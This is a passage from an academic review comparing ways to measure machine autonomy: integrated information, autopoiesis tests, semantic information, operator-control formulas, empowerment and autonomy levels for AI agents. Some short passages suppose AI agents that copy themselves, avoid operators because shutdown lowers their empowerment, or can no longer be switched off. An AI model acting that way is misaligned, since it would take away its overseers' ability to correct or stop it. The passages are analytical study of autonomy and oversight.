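Their example has two cells, each updated from the state of both. One computes OR, which gives 1 if either value is 1, and the other computes AND, which gives 1 only if both are. The OR cell holds 1 and the AND cell holds 0, before and after the update. Three of the four possible earlier states produce a 1 in the OR cell, and that cell already held 1 in two of those three. Given the 1 after the update, the probability that the OR cell held 1 before it therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and α for this cause is $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415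 bits.

The two cells' joint state also has its own cause. Only two earlier states could have produced it, so the actual earlier state has a probability of 1/2. Considering the cells separately and multiplying their probabilities gives only 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The link between the earlier and current joint states therefore contributes an extra $\log_2(9/8)$, or about 0.17 bits.

Juel and colleagues applied the measure to small simulated agents that evolved to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each agent had up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. In one example, the state of the first motor had a cause of 1.415 bits, made up of one sensor and one hidden node. The state of the second motor and the joint state of both motors each had a cause of 0.415 bits, made up of one sensor and two hidden nodes. Juel and colleagues divide the credit for each cause equally among its nodes,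 so the hidden nodes get 1.26 of the total 2.25 bits, or 56%.

They evolved 50 populations in each of three conditions: a baseline, a version with only one sensor, and a harder task with more kinds of blocks. Hidden nodes had a larger share of the causes in the one-sensor agents than in the baseline. This is partly because those agents have fewer sensors that can be causes, but the hidden nodes' total causal strength also rose. In the harder task, the hidden share was about the same as in the baseline, but the causes involved more nodes.

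Juel and colleagues also traced each chain of causes back up to 15 steps. The chains were stronger and lasted longer in both demanding conditions, which fits the greater need for memory there. The one-sensor results come from the 11 populations that reached at least 80% success, so they describe successful solutions rather than typical ones.

Tracing causes backwards also distinguishes the example machines. If the last cell is the output, the copier's action comes directly from the input. The delay line's action has an internal cause, but that cause comes from the input one step earlier. In the parity machine, the cell and the input are equal causes at every step. The clock's causal chain stays inside the machine, while the recording coin's chain ends at a toss that has no cause. Tracing causes therefore improves on self-prediction, which gave the clock and the recording coin the same score.

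The method has two weak points. Philosophers disagree about whether the cause of a cause is always a cause of the final event, and Juel and colleagues leave the question open. The method also divides credit equally, which is rather crude. Albantakis later replaced the equal division with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each node with its average contribution. In her agents, this score did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy.

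### Cost, lattices and versions

The search for the least damaging cut becomes impractical as the system grows. A system of $n$ elements has $2^n - 2$ one-way cuts, which is 254 for eight elements and more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred. The analyst also has to examine every mechanism and, to find borders, every subset of elements. *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory* (Aguilera, 2019) states that the third version of the theory is difficult to apply to systems with more than about a dozen units.

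Even the yeast study used a shortcut that considers only cuts around single nodes. For eight nodes, this reduces the number of cuts from 254 to 16. Φ is the minimum over all cuts, so leaving some out can raise the result but never lower it. The positive values in that study are therefore upper bounds, but the backbone's value of 0 is exact because Φ can't be negative.

Defenders can reply that a quantity may be real even if it is hard to compute, and that approximations exist. Aguilera and Di Paolo's solution works for very large systems, but only if the units within each region are alike. Farnsworth mentions estimators that need only a record of a system's activity, but these don't use the interventions that distinguish the clock from two separate flipping cells. No method avoids both problems for a trained network with millions of different units.

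Another objection is that Φ can be high for systems that seem unrelated to what it is meant to measure. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued on his blog that simple, regular networks of logic gates could have an arbitrarily large Φ. The debate came to focus on a square lattice of XOR gates. Cutting a lattice of $n$ gates in half severs about $\sqrt{n}$ connections, so the loss grows with the size of the lattice, even though the lattice performs no interesting task.

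Tononi accepted this consequence. He argued that intuitions about such systems are unreliable, and that grid-like areas of the brain may underlie our experience of space. This reply depends on the theory's claims about consciousness, so it does not help someone who uses Φ to measure autonomy. Two-part definitions like the one Juel and colleagues suggest give a better answer. A lattice without sensors or motors performs no actions, so it is not an agent, no matter how high its Φ is. With such a definition, however, Φ no longer ranks systems by autonomy, since a large lattice could score higher than a bacterium.

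The result for the lattice also depends on which cuts the analyst allows. If these include cuts that isolate a single gate, the smallest loss may not grow with the size of the lattice. The delay line is a simpler example of this dependence. Its Φ is 0 because the analyst cuts one direction at a time. If each cut severed both directions, every cut would lose 1 bit and the delay line would count as integrated.

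Such choices have changed as the theory developed. The yeast study used the third version, from 2014, with the earth mover's distance, while the fourth, from 2023, uses a different distance measure. The theory's principles are meant to describe conscious experience, so they give no independent reason to prefer one version as a measure of autonomy, even though proponents can fairly say that later versions follow from them more closely. Anyone who compares two agents should at least use the same version for both and check whether their ranking changes under another.

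## Autonomy as self-production and self-maintenance

Φ depends on how a system's parts constrain each other, not on where the parts came from. The clock's two cells set each other's values, but neither can build or repair the other, so if one burns out the clock stops for good. Maturana, Varela and many of their successors consider the ability to build and repair parts more important than any pattern of influence between them. They hold that a system governs itself only if it makes and maintains itself, so a designed controller is not autonomous, however complex its behaviour.

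Autonomy literally means giving laws to oneself. Barandiaran argues in *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy* that a system must first have a self to do this, and that it has one only if its own processes keep producing it. Varela (1997) adds that this identity gives the system a point of reference for its interactions. A bacterium's metabolism needs sugar, so sugar is good for the bacterium regardless of any observer. A thermostat set to 20 degrees doesn't depend on the temperature in this way, since its owner chose the target and the device would last just as long at 15 degrees. A thermostat that could learn and plan ahead would behave in far more complex ways, but the target would still be the owner's. The Encyclopaedia Autopoietica, a glossary of autopoietic theory, uses the term *allopoiesis* for cases like this, where a system's operation results in something other than its own maintenance.

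The argument concerns what keeps the system going now, not how it began, so it holds even if evolution set the bacterium's goals just as the owner set the thermostat's. *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) allows that people might one day create a truly autonomous system. We might then call it alive, and its artificial origin would be secondary.

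### The six-point test

Beer observes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that scientists usually define life by its components or its characteristics. Autopoiesis is instead a form of organisation, so an observer has to find out how a system's parts and boundary come about. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) sets out a six-step test for this, and a system fails the test at the first "no".

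The table applies the steps to the Mars rover and to a software agent. The agent is a program that calls a language model, keeps notes in files and runs inside a container, a part of a computer that the operating system seals off from other programs. The table also includes the answers after the first failure, to show how far each system is from passing.

| Step | Mars rover | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
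| 1. Can an observer identify the system's boundary? | Yes, the outer shell | Yes, the container |
| 2. Can the observer describe components within it? | Yes | Yes: code, model weights, notes |
| 3. Do the components' properties determine how they interact and change? | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Do the boundary's components form it through their own interactions? | Debatable | No |
| 5. Do processes in the system produce the boundary's components? | No | No |
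| 6. Do they produce all the other components too? | No | Only the notes and perhaps some code |

The rover's answer to the fourth question is debatable because its panels hold each other in place, but only after engineers bolt them together. The answer to the fifth is clear because a factory made the panels and the rover cannot make more.

A robot that printed its own panels would get further through the test, which has a loophole in step 6. This step allows a component that the system does not produce if the production of other components permanently depends on it. Varela and colleagues needed this exception for their simulated cell, in which nothing produces the catalyst that makes the membrane. A hypothetical box could contain only a plastic printer, a controller and a power supply, inside panels with magnetic edges that snap together. The printer would replace worn panels, using pellets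 that fall in through a hatch. Making panels would permanently require every part that the box does not make, so on a literal reading the box would pass all six steps, though few people would call it autonomous. Removing the exception would exclude both the box and the simulated cell.

The software agent fails at step 4. Its container has an exact boundary, but the operating system sets and enforces it. An agent that rewrote its code and launched copies of itself would do better on the last step, but it would still rely on the platform to create each container.

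This result does not rule out software in general. Varela and colleagues presented their computer simulation as a minimal case that satisfies the conditions for autopoiesis. Its membrane exists only in a simulated space, and ordinary hardware does all the physical work. Anyone who requires physical self-production must therefore reject the founders' example or treat it as only a model of autopoiesis.

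In *Social Autopoiesis?* (2014), Urrestarazu uses the six steps as a validation test for possible autopoietic systems outside biology. He argues that a boundary and some autonomous behaviour are not enough. The observer must also look inside the boundary and record how components produce each other, where they are and when they interact. (The complexity ratio that Fernández and colleagues call autopoiesis requires none of these observations.)

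His main case is human organisations, where the result depends on what counts as a component. If the components are people in physical space, he concludes that an organisation cannot be autopoietic, because it could reach the necessary level of autonomy only by restricting its members more than spontaneous human behaviour allows. If the components are processes in which people take part, some organisations might be autopoietic, provided an observer can check every step in the particular case. The same choice arises with software, whose components could be files or running computations. An examiner should therefore fix the components and the space before starting, or a favourable description may decide the result.

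### Constraints, work and choice

In *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos place autopoiesis in a wider tradition of theories about biological autonomy. Much of the later work in that tradition examines what a system needs, besides self-maintenance, to be autonomous. A candle flame, for example, maintains itself to some extent. After a light puff of air, its temperature rises and the upward flow of air resumes. Moreno and colleagues argue that the flame is not autonomous, because it only reacts to disturbances and cannot select an action. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee held that selection requires internal constraints that can channel a process in one of several possible directions. Without them, physical laws simply take the system from one state to the next.

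Stuart Kauffman described how such constraints could sustain themselves. He defines work as a constrained release of energy. In an engine, the cylinder makes the expanding gas push the piston instead of spreading in all directions. But building a cylinder also takes work. In an autonomous system, the constraints direct energy into work that rebuilds them, whereas the motion of an engine's piston never produces a new cylinder.

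Moreno and others later developed this idea as *closure of constraints*. A constraint channels a process without being used up while the process runs. Closure means that the constraints depend on each other to be produced and maintained. In a cell, for example, enzymes direct the reactions that make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. The clock has a positive Φ but no closure of constraints.

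Critics have proposed systems that appear to meet this condition but are intuitively not alive. One reply is that biologists should judge the theory by the experimental models it leads to, not by whether it defines life correctly. That may be a fair way to judge the theory, but a test of autonomy has to classify cases correctly.

Closure also explains little about a system's behaviour, so Moreno and colleagues distinguish *constitutive* processes, which produce the system, from *interactive* ones, which control its exchanges with the environment. Their example is a cell that pumps ions across its membrane to avoid an osmotic crisis, in which water flows in or out uncontrollably. The pump depends on reactions inside the cell, and the cell would not survive without the pump, so interaction is part of self-maintenance.

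On this view, autonomy can come in degrees, since two cells may produce themselves equally fully while one has much more control over how its surroundings affect it. Collier (2002), in *What is Autonomy?*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree throughout. He calls a system autonomous if it uses its own information to modify itself and its environment in ways that enhance its survival. How autonomous it is depends on its own organisation relative to that of its interactions with the environment. He criticises autopoiesis for treating autonomous systems as closed to information, when organisms constantly use information from outside.

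Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that Ezequiel Di Paolo regards autopoiesis as all-or-nothing and adds a second, graded property, *adaptivity*. An adaptive system detects that its situation is getting worse and acts to improve it. In theory, a system could produce itself without being adaptive if nothing had yet disturbed it.

### Three conditions on agency

In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde combined these ideas in a definition of agency. They began with what existing definitions share, the idea of a system that does something by itself according to certain goals or norms. Each part of this became a condition:

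- *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its environment through its own activity, rather than being marked off by an observer or designer.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is a source of its interaction with the environment, which it modulates instead of merely undergoing.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates this interaction according to norms that follow from its own conditions of survival.

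A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It produces its own membrane and metabolism, it changes its position relative to the sugar, and its need for nutrients makes some movements better than others. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease starts inside the person, but it isn't an action because it serves no norm of theirs. When a nurse turns a patient in bed, the movement is good for the patient, but it isn't the patient's action because the nurse produces it.

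The conditions are harder to apply when the boundary is uncertain. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde deny that a newborn kitten acts when its mother moves it closer to keep it warm. Fred Cummins replied that if an observer treats the feline family as one system, the movement comes from within that system. The first condition is supposed to stop observers from drawing the boundary this way, because it requires a boundary that the system produces, not just a statistical one such as a Markov blanket. But a family also does a good deal to maintain itself, so the condition does not clearly exclude it.

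### Information that keeps a system in existence

None of these definitions produces a number. Kolchinsky and Wolpert come closest to a measure in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, where they ask how much a system's information about its environment helps it to continue existing. They run the system and its environment forward twice from time 0 to a later time τ. Before the second run, they scramble the correlations between system and environment, so that each starts with the same range of states as in the first run but carries no information about the other.

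They then compare the system's *viability*, its degree of existence, which they define as negative entropy:

$$V = -H(X_\tau) = \sum_x p(x_\tau)\log_2 p(x_\tau).$$

The reasoning is that an organism can be alive in far fewer arrangements of its atoms than it can be dead, so high entropy makes survival unlikely. The *value of information* is the viability lost through scrambling:

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}.$$

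Moving a rock to another field barely affects how long it lasts, because rocks disintegrate equally slowly anywhere. The same is true of a hurricane that moves to another region with a warm ocean and a cold atmosphere. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where is more likely to die in an unfamiliar forest, so its information about its own forest has a high value.

Suppose food lies to the left or right of an agent with equal probability, and the agent knows which. It has time to try only one side. If it finds food, it ends in a single "fed" state. Otherwise it dies and ends in one of 16 equally likely configurations. With its knowledge intact, the agent always survives, so the entropy of its final state is 0. With its knowledge scrambled, it dies half the time. The entropy is then 1 bit for whether it died plus half of 4 bits for the configuration, or 3 bits. The value of the agent's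 1 bit of information is therefore 3 bits.

Some information may have no effect on survival. If the agent also has 1,000 bits about the shapes of clouds, scrambling those bits does not change its chance of surviving. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore define *semantic information* as the smallest amount of information that preserves the system's actual viability, which in this example is 1 bit out of 1,001.

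Their own model has five locations in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and can eat anything within one step. It has 2.32 bits of information about the food's location, but it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle locations because it can eat from any of them without moving. That leaves 1.37 bits of semantic information, with a value of 22.1 bits. A second agent has the same knowledge but moves away from the food. It also has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but with a value of −13.7 bits.

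Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest treating autonomous agency as a matter of degree that rises with a system's semantic information, but they leave open whether to measure that information by its amount, its value or in some other way. The choice matters because the two agents are equally autonomous when judged by amount, even though the second uses its knowledge in a way that makes it starve.

All five example machines have a value of 0. Scrambling never changes the entropy of their later states, because the clock ignores its input and the other four end up in random states either way. Stored noise and remembered input raised the self-prediction score, but they do not raise this measure.

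However, the results depend heavily on the definition of viability. If death has 1,024 possible configurations instead of 16, the value of the food-seeker's information in the two-sided example doubles to 6 bits, although its behaviour and chance of survival stay the same. Defining viability by entropy can also give reliable failure a high score, because many machines fail into one predictable state, such as "off". The table compares the food-seeker with an agent that always goes to the wrong side, using three definitions of viability.

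| Agent | Negative entropy, 16 dead configurations | Negative entropy, one dead state | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-seeker | +3 bits | +1 bit | +0.5 |
| Food-avoider | −1 bit | +1 bit | −0.5 |

In the middle column, the avoider's knowledge makes its death certain, and certainty means low entropy, so the measure counts the knowledge as beneficial. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being in a viable state, and they mention the probability of survival as an alternative. Calculating that probability requires a list of viable states, which is easy to write for a robot with a battery but extremely difficult for a real bacterium.

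They also acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, whereas enactivists, who ground cognition in a living body's activity, want norms that belong to the system. They respond that almost any goal requires the system to survive, so viability is less arbitrary than a goal chosen for one scenario. They hope that researchers will eventually derive the viability function from the dynamics of the system and its environment.

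Even with a perfect viability function, the measure would capture the use of information for survival, not self-production. This is closer to Di Paolo's adaptivity than to autopoiesis. For a robot vacuum cleaner that remembers where its charging dock is, information has a positive value because scrambling that memory reduces the robot's viability, yet the robot makes none of its own parts. A cell in a constant, well-stirred broth needs very little information about its surroundings, so it could score close to 0 even though it produces itself completely.

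### The dispute over artificial agents

Barandiaran offers a way for artificial agents to qualify as autonomous without a metabolism. An animal's metabolism builds its neurons and keeps them alive, but it does not determine what they do from moment to moment. Chemical reactions are too slow to steer a large, fast-moving body, so the nervous system became partly independent of them. The metabolism also depends on the nervous system, because the animal starves if its nervous system cannot guide it to food.

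Barandiaran concludes that researchers can study behaviour as a domain of its own. A simulation can represent metabolism with a few essential variables, such as an energy level, that must stay within limits. An agent has *behavioural adaptive autonomy* if it keeps these variables within their limits by adjusting its own interaction with the environment. This is stricter than most notions of behavioural autonomy because the behaviour has to serve the agent's continued existence.

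This is a reasonable way to study animals, but a less convincing reason to call the simulated agent autonomous. An animal's body fails when it runs out of energy, whereas a simulated agent stops only because a programmer wrote a rule that makes it stop. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno argued that a robot would have to construct itself to be truly autonomous.

A later version of the idea applies self-maintenance to behaviour. Habits persist only if an agent keeps exercising them, and each can create the conditions for others. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros describe a network of such habits as a second kind of individual, on top of the metabolic one. If so, a robot whose habits strengthened with use, faded without it and depended on each other could have an identity to maintain. An experimenter could look for this by suppressing one habit and checking whether others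 decay or the network restores the suppressed habit.

Tomczyk points out that none of the three conditions mentions life. She argues that two kinds of system meet them without being alive as wholes: a person closely coupled with a device, such as a smartphone, and a social group that sets its own norms. She infers that autonomous agency could arise from non-biological processes. An artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever creates one, would function just like an organism but not be alive in the biological sense. For it to be autonomous, its makers could not design it fully and would have to leave it considerable room to produce and maintain itself.

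Her examples support this only in part. She concedes that both meet the conditions of normativity and asymmetry because of the living people in them. The examples show that an autonomous whole need not be an organism, but not that a system without living parts could qualify, a question she deliberately leaves aside. Whether groups qualify is also disputed. John Mingers objects that a group does not produce its members, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this objection by treating acts of communication as the components, but Mingers replied that Luhmann does not explain how communications arise from the people who take part in them.

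Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models and conclude that the models fail two and partly fail the third. They find no individuality, because a model's activity does not produce the model, and people and other machines maintain it. They also find it hard to say what the individual would be. The text being processed, the fixed mathematical operations and the hardware are all candidates, but none of them sustains the others the way a cell's parts sustain one another.

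On normativity, they argue that a model's standards come from a training objective that people chose, and that nothing is at stake for the model when it fails. They add that models never realise their mistakes unless someone prompts them. That evidence is weak, because models trained to reason step by step often correct themselves partway through an answer. But the main argument does not depend on it, because a model can become very good at detecting errors without having set the standard that defines them.

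The third verdict is less clear-cut. A bare model only responds to a prompt, but it also takes its own earlier output as input while generating text. Developers add memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and cooperation with other models, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions make the system more of a source of its interactions. They still call the extended system an *automaton*. It can have a great deal of operational autonomy, carrying out long sequences of operations without human intervention, but it has no constitutive autonomy because it cannot define its own identity and norms.

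These conclusions concern how a model exists rather than how well it performs, so higher benchmark scores cannot change them. A harder case for Barandiaran and Almendros would be an agent that had to earn money to pay for its computing and that its host deleted if the money ran out. The agent would have something at stake, and scrambling its knowledge of its customers would reduce its chance of survival. Enactivists could answer that the host imposes the deletion rule and that the rule does not follow from how the agent is built, but a bacterium's environment also determines which actions keep it alive. A better answer is that the bacterium would break down without its own activity even if nothing attacked it, whereas the agent's files would remain intact if the host forgot to delete them.

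### A threshold or a scale

One advantage of a yes-or-no criterion here is that a developer cannot meet it by adding memory or noise, both of which raise self-prediction. A row of cells for storing coin tosses fails the six-point test, however long it is, because it does not produce its own cells. The criterion also ranks the bacterium above the rover, as any measure of constitutive autonomy should.

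But the test gives the same result for a thermostat, a rover and the most capable software agent, so it cannot rank them or show change from one year to the next. Nor can an examiner turn it into a scale by counting the steps a system passes, because almost any machine passes the first three and the result depends almost entirely on the last two.

A graded score can register smaller differences. If viability is measured by survival probability, an examiner could compare two vacuum cleaners and find that one makes better use of information about its dock. But this score would also put the vacuum cleaner and the bacterium on the same scale without counting self-production. Di Paolo pairs a threshold with a graded property, which suggests reporting the two results separately, since a single total would hide which of them a system lacked.

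Neither result shows whether people can control the system. A software agent that its operators can no longer switch off might still fail at step 4, because it did not make its own container.

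## Autonomy as control over outcomes and freedom from operators

The engineers who run a city's traffic lights want to know how much of a light's behaviour operators still have to set, and how much the light can change on its own. They have little reason to ask whether it could build itself. On this view, autonomy is a relation between a system and either its operators or the outcomes its actions can bring about. Either relation can change while the machine stays the same, as when the Mars rover's operators stop approving its daily plans.

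Freedom from operators and control over outcomes need separate measures because a machine can have one without the other. A crane can lift many tonnes but moves only as its driver directs, while a weather station can run without an operator but has almost no effect on its surroundings.

### Counting control bits

Organic computing is a German research initiative that began in the early 2000s and works on machines that organise themselves, such as networks of traffic lights. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, explain that giving these systems more autonomy should reduce the complexity that users, administrators and developers face. The initiative is still meant to let people intervene. Schmeck (2008), in *Organic Computing*, contrasts it with autonomic computing, an IBM programme that takes human users out of the control loop.

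Schmeck (2010), in *Adaptivity and Self-organisation in Organic Computing Systems*, describes a *degree of autonomy* that runs from direct control by the user to complete control by a controller inside the system. The formula appears in the 2008 talk, which presents joint work with Christian Müller-Schloer. They picture a system with two layers. The lower layer does the work, and the upper layer observes it and adjusts its settings. A user outside the system gives it goals and may also change some settings directly. If $V_i$ is the logarithm of the number of configurations of the lower layer, and $V_e$ the logarithm of the number of configurations open to the user, the degree of autonomy is

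$$\alpha = \frac{V_i - V_e}{V_i}.$$

Suppose the lights at a junction have 1,024 possible settings, which is 10 bits. The control room can only choose one of four goals, such as shorter delays or fewer stops, which is 2 bits. The degree of autonomy is then (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. It would be 1 if the control room had no choices, which Schmeck calls undesirable because nobody outside could then control the system. It would be negative if the control room could set every light directly and adjust the controller as well, because $V_e$ would then be larger than $V_i$.

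This version counts the control that people could exert. A dynamic version counts the control they do exert between times $t_1$ and $t_2$:

$$\beta = \frac{\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\big(v_i(t) - v_e(t)\big)\,dt}{\int_{t_1}^{t_2} v_i(t)\,dt}.$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_e$ are the bits of internal and external control at each moment. If the junction's controller makes 10 bits of decisions in an hour and the control room sends 2, β is also 0.8. If a street festival then forces the control room to send 15 bits in an hour while the controller still makes 10, β falls to −0.5. Schmeck's ideal, *controlled self-organisation*, combines a low static degree of self-organisation with a high dynamic one, so people have many ways to intervene but seldom need to.

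The distinction between potential and actual control is useful for any machine that people supervise. However, both formulas count bits regardless of their effect. Suppose the Mars rover makes 1,000 bits of decisions a day and its operators answer yes or no to the resulting plan. Their answer is 1 bit, so β is 0.999, and dropping the approval step raises it only to 1. The ranking is correct, but the difference is very small given that one "no" keeps the rover still all day. An off switch also counts as 1 bit, the same as a switch that changes the colour of a status light.

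A designer can also raise α by adding settings that don't matter. If the junction gets a decorative display with 1,024 patterns, $V_i$ doubles to 20 bits and α rises from 0.8 to 0.9, although traffic flows as before. An examiner would have to decide which settings count, and the formula includes no rule for this.

The degree of autonomy also does not measure whether a system copes well on its own. Schmeck treats this separately, calling a system *adaptive* with respect to a set of disturbances if it returns to an acceptable state after each of them without outside control. A junction whose controller causes a traffic jam every morning can still have a β of 1 if nobody in the control room intervenes.

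### Independence and task complexity

A washing machine needs no help during a wash, but few people would call it as autonomous as a self-driving car. Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, account for this by multiplying a system's independence by a term for the complexity of its task:

$$\alpha_i = I_i\left(1 - e^{-C_i/\lambda}\right).$$

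$I_i$ is the share of all interactions in the task that entity $i$ initiates. $C_i$ is the complexity of its task, ideally measured by the number of ways to carry it out and the uncertainty involved. The benchmark λ represents the most complex task that technology can manage at the time. The exponential makes autonomy 0 for a task without choices and keeps it below 1 however complex the task is.

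Their main example is a coffee machine that uses capsules. The user takes and places a capsule and a cup, turns the machine on and selects the strength. The machine heats the water, brews the coffee and dispenses it. Beernaert and colleagues weight each interaction by its duration, which gives 35 seconds for the user and 90 for the machine, so the machine's independence is 90/125 = 72%. They assign its task a complexity of 0.5 and set λ to 1. Its autonomy is then

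$$0.72 \times (1 - e^{-0.5}) = 0.283,$$

or 28.3%. The user has only 28% of the independence but makes more choices, so Beernaert and colleagues assign a complexity of 1, which results in an autonomy of 17.7%.

They then consider two changes to the design. In the first, the machine fetches its own capsules and cups. In the second, it also observes the user and picks a suitable coffee. They represent this second change by swapping the two complexity values.

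| Design | Machine's independence | Machine's autonomy | User's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 28.3% | 17.7% |
| Fetches capsules and cups | 98.2% | 38.6% | 1.1% |
| Chooses the coffee | 72% | 45.5% | 11.0% |
| Both changes | 98.2% | 62.1% | 0.7% |

The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate ones because the formula multiplies its two terms. The table also shows that the user loses as the machine gains. The independence of all the entities in a task always adds up to 1, so one entity can become more independent only if another becomes less so. Beernaert and colleagues apply this to cars and suggest that the push for vehicle autonomy comes from a wish to reduce the driver's role.

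The formula works better for the clock than organic computing's degree of autonomy does. Under the formula, a machine that always does the same thing without help is fully automated but has low autonomy, because its task involves no choice. The formula also improves on self-prediction, under which the clock scored higher for being regular.

Weighting interactions by their duration is less convincing. The machine's three steps last 15 seconds each but contribute 90 seconds, because a step counts once for every thing it involves. Counting each step only once would reduce the machine's independence from 72% to 56%. Either way, the user's decisions about whether to have coffee and how strong to make it count for much less than heating the water, because together they take two seconds. Beernaert and colleagues allow other weights, such as how critical an interaction is, but then the analyst has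 to judge what is critical.

Task complexity depends even more on judgement. Beernaert and colleagues say they assigned the values subjectively and have no suitable measure of uncertainty. Raising the machine's complexity from 0.5 to 1 adds more to its autonomy than enabling it to fetch its own cups.

The benchmark also makes a system's autonomy decline as technology advances. A system with an independence of 0.5 and a task complexity of 2.5 has an autonomy of 0.46 when λ is 1. If technology advances and λ doubles, its autonomy on the same task drops to 0.36. This fits the way people stop being impressed by older technology, such as washing machines. But it makes little sense if autonomy means freedom from operators, because an unsupervised machine remains unsupervised when a better model comes out.

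### Empowerment

Neither formula measures how far an agent's actions reach. *Empowerment* is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* while looking for a goal that would suit any agent in any environment. They noticed that animals seek dominance, people seek money, and Othello players try to keep many moves available. Each of these provides more options, which are useful even before one knows what to do with them.

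Let $A_t^n$ be a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $Y_{t+n}$ the sensor reading after the last of them. Then

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n; Y_{t+n}).$$

The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions. In communication theory, this is the capacity of a channel with the agent's actions as the sender and its sensors as the receiver. Unlike plain mutual information, channel capacity is directional and requires the analyst to set the actions freely, so it is an interventional measure.

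An example is an agent on a grid that can move one cell left, right, forward or back, or stay where it is, and that senses its position. In the open, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment for one step is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, and trying either has the same result as staying put. Only three outcomes remain, so empowerment is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. At the end of a corridor, it is 1 bit. In the open, the agent can reach 13 cells in two steps, for an empowerment of 3.70 bits, and 61 cells in five steps, for 5.93 bits.

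When Klyubin and colleagues placed a fixed box on the open grid, five-step empowerment fell to as little as 5.86 bits near the box, because the box blocked some paths. When the agent could push the box and see where it went, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could also control the box's position. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box, because empowerment measures only the effects that the agent can perceive.

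Noise does not raise empowerment, which is an advantage over self-prediction. If an agent has two actions and its sensor reports the wrong one 10% of the time, empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. Storing old coin tosses does not raise it either. All five example machines have an empowerment of 0 because nothing they do affects their input. Researchers have since estimated empowerment for language-model agents.

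An agent can have high empowerment without self-determination, because the calculation does not include how the agent chooses its actions. A toy car on the open grid has 2.32 bits of empowerment whether it steers itself, follows a coin toss or obeys a child with a remote control. It would still have 2.32 bits if it always turned left, because empowerment depends on what the agent could do. Klyubin and colleagues make this assumption explicit by treating the actions as independent of the system's state. Conversely, a prisoner in a small cell has few possible outcomes but full control over the choice among them.

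An agent that *seeks* empowerment has a rule for choosing its actions. Klyubin and colleagues recommend this rule when everything else is equal. They point out that if a predator eats the agent, all its actions have the same effect and its empowerment is 0. By the same reasoning, being switched off would reduce empowerment to 0, so an agent that sought only empowerment would have a reason to avoid its operators. Even then, its high score would come from its options, and an observer would need other evidence to tell that it was pursuing them.

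The formula becomes more useful for measuring freedom from operators if it runs in the other direction. Treat the operator's commands as the sender and the machine's next state as the receiver, and the result is the operator's control over the machine. In the table, the operator of each example machine sets its input bit. For the degree of autonomy α, the cells count as the internal configuration and the input as the only outside control. (This stretches Schmeck's formula, which assumes a controller that these machines don't have.)

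| Machine | Degree of autonomy α | Operator's control if the present state is visible (bits) | Operator's control if it is hidden (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recording coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity machine | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay line | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The clock and the recording coin are completely free from their operator, but this is little evidence that they govern themselves. The delay line shows again why bits of configuration are a poor guide. Operator control stays at 1 bit however many cells the line has, so a line with 100 cells would have an α of 0.99 even though the operator supplies everything in it.

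An operator who can see the parity machine's state can put it into either state at will. If the state is hidden, the operator can still choose whether to flip the cell but has no influence over which state it ends up in. People who supervise a machine therefore need to monitor it as well as command it. Counting the available commands would not distinguish these two cases.

### Levels and task lengths for AI agents

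Developers now use the word "agent" for language models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition of the term. They treat autonomy as one of five dimensions and define it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. Of the companies they quote, OpenAI emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes a model directing its own processes and use of tools. An agent could meet Anthropic's definition and still frequently ask its user for permission.

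*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the role of its user. From least to most autonomy for the agent, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. With a coding agent, an operator would direct each change to the program, a collaborator would share the work, a consultant would answer the agent's questions, an approver would permit or refuse certain steps, and an observer would only watch.

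Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability and its operating environment. The rover's operators, for example, move from approver to observer when they stop checking its plans. A very capable agent can run at the lowest level if its user wants to direct every step.

Levels are easy to explain and to write into a policy, but they only rank agents. The step from collaborator to consultant may not be as large as the step from approver to observer, so an average level for a company's agents would have no clear meaning. A user's nominal role can also differ from their real one. An approver who clicks "yes" on every request without reading it is in practice an observer, much as a junction can have a low α and a high β. Users may also not know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and others in which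 some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

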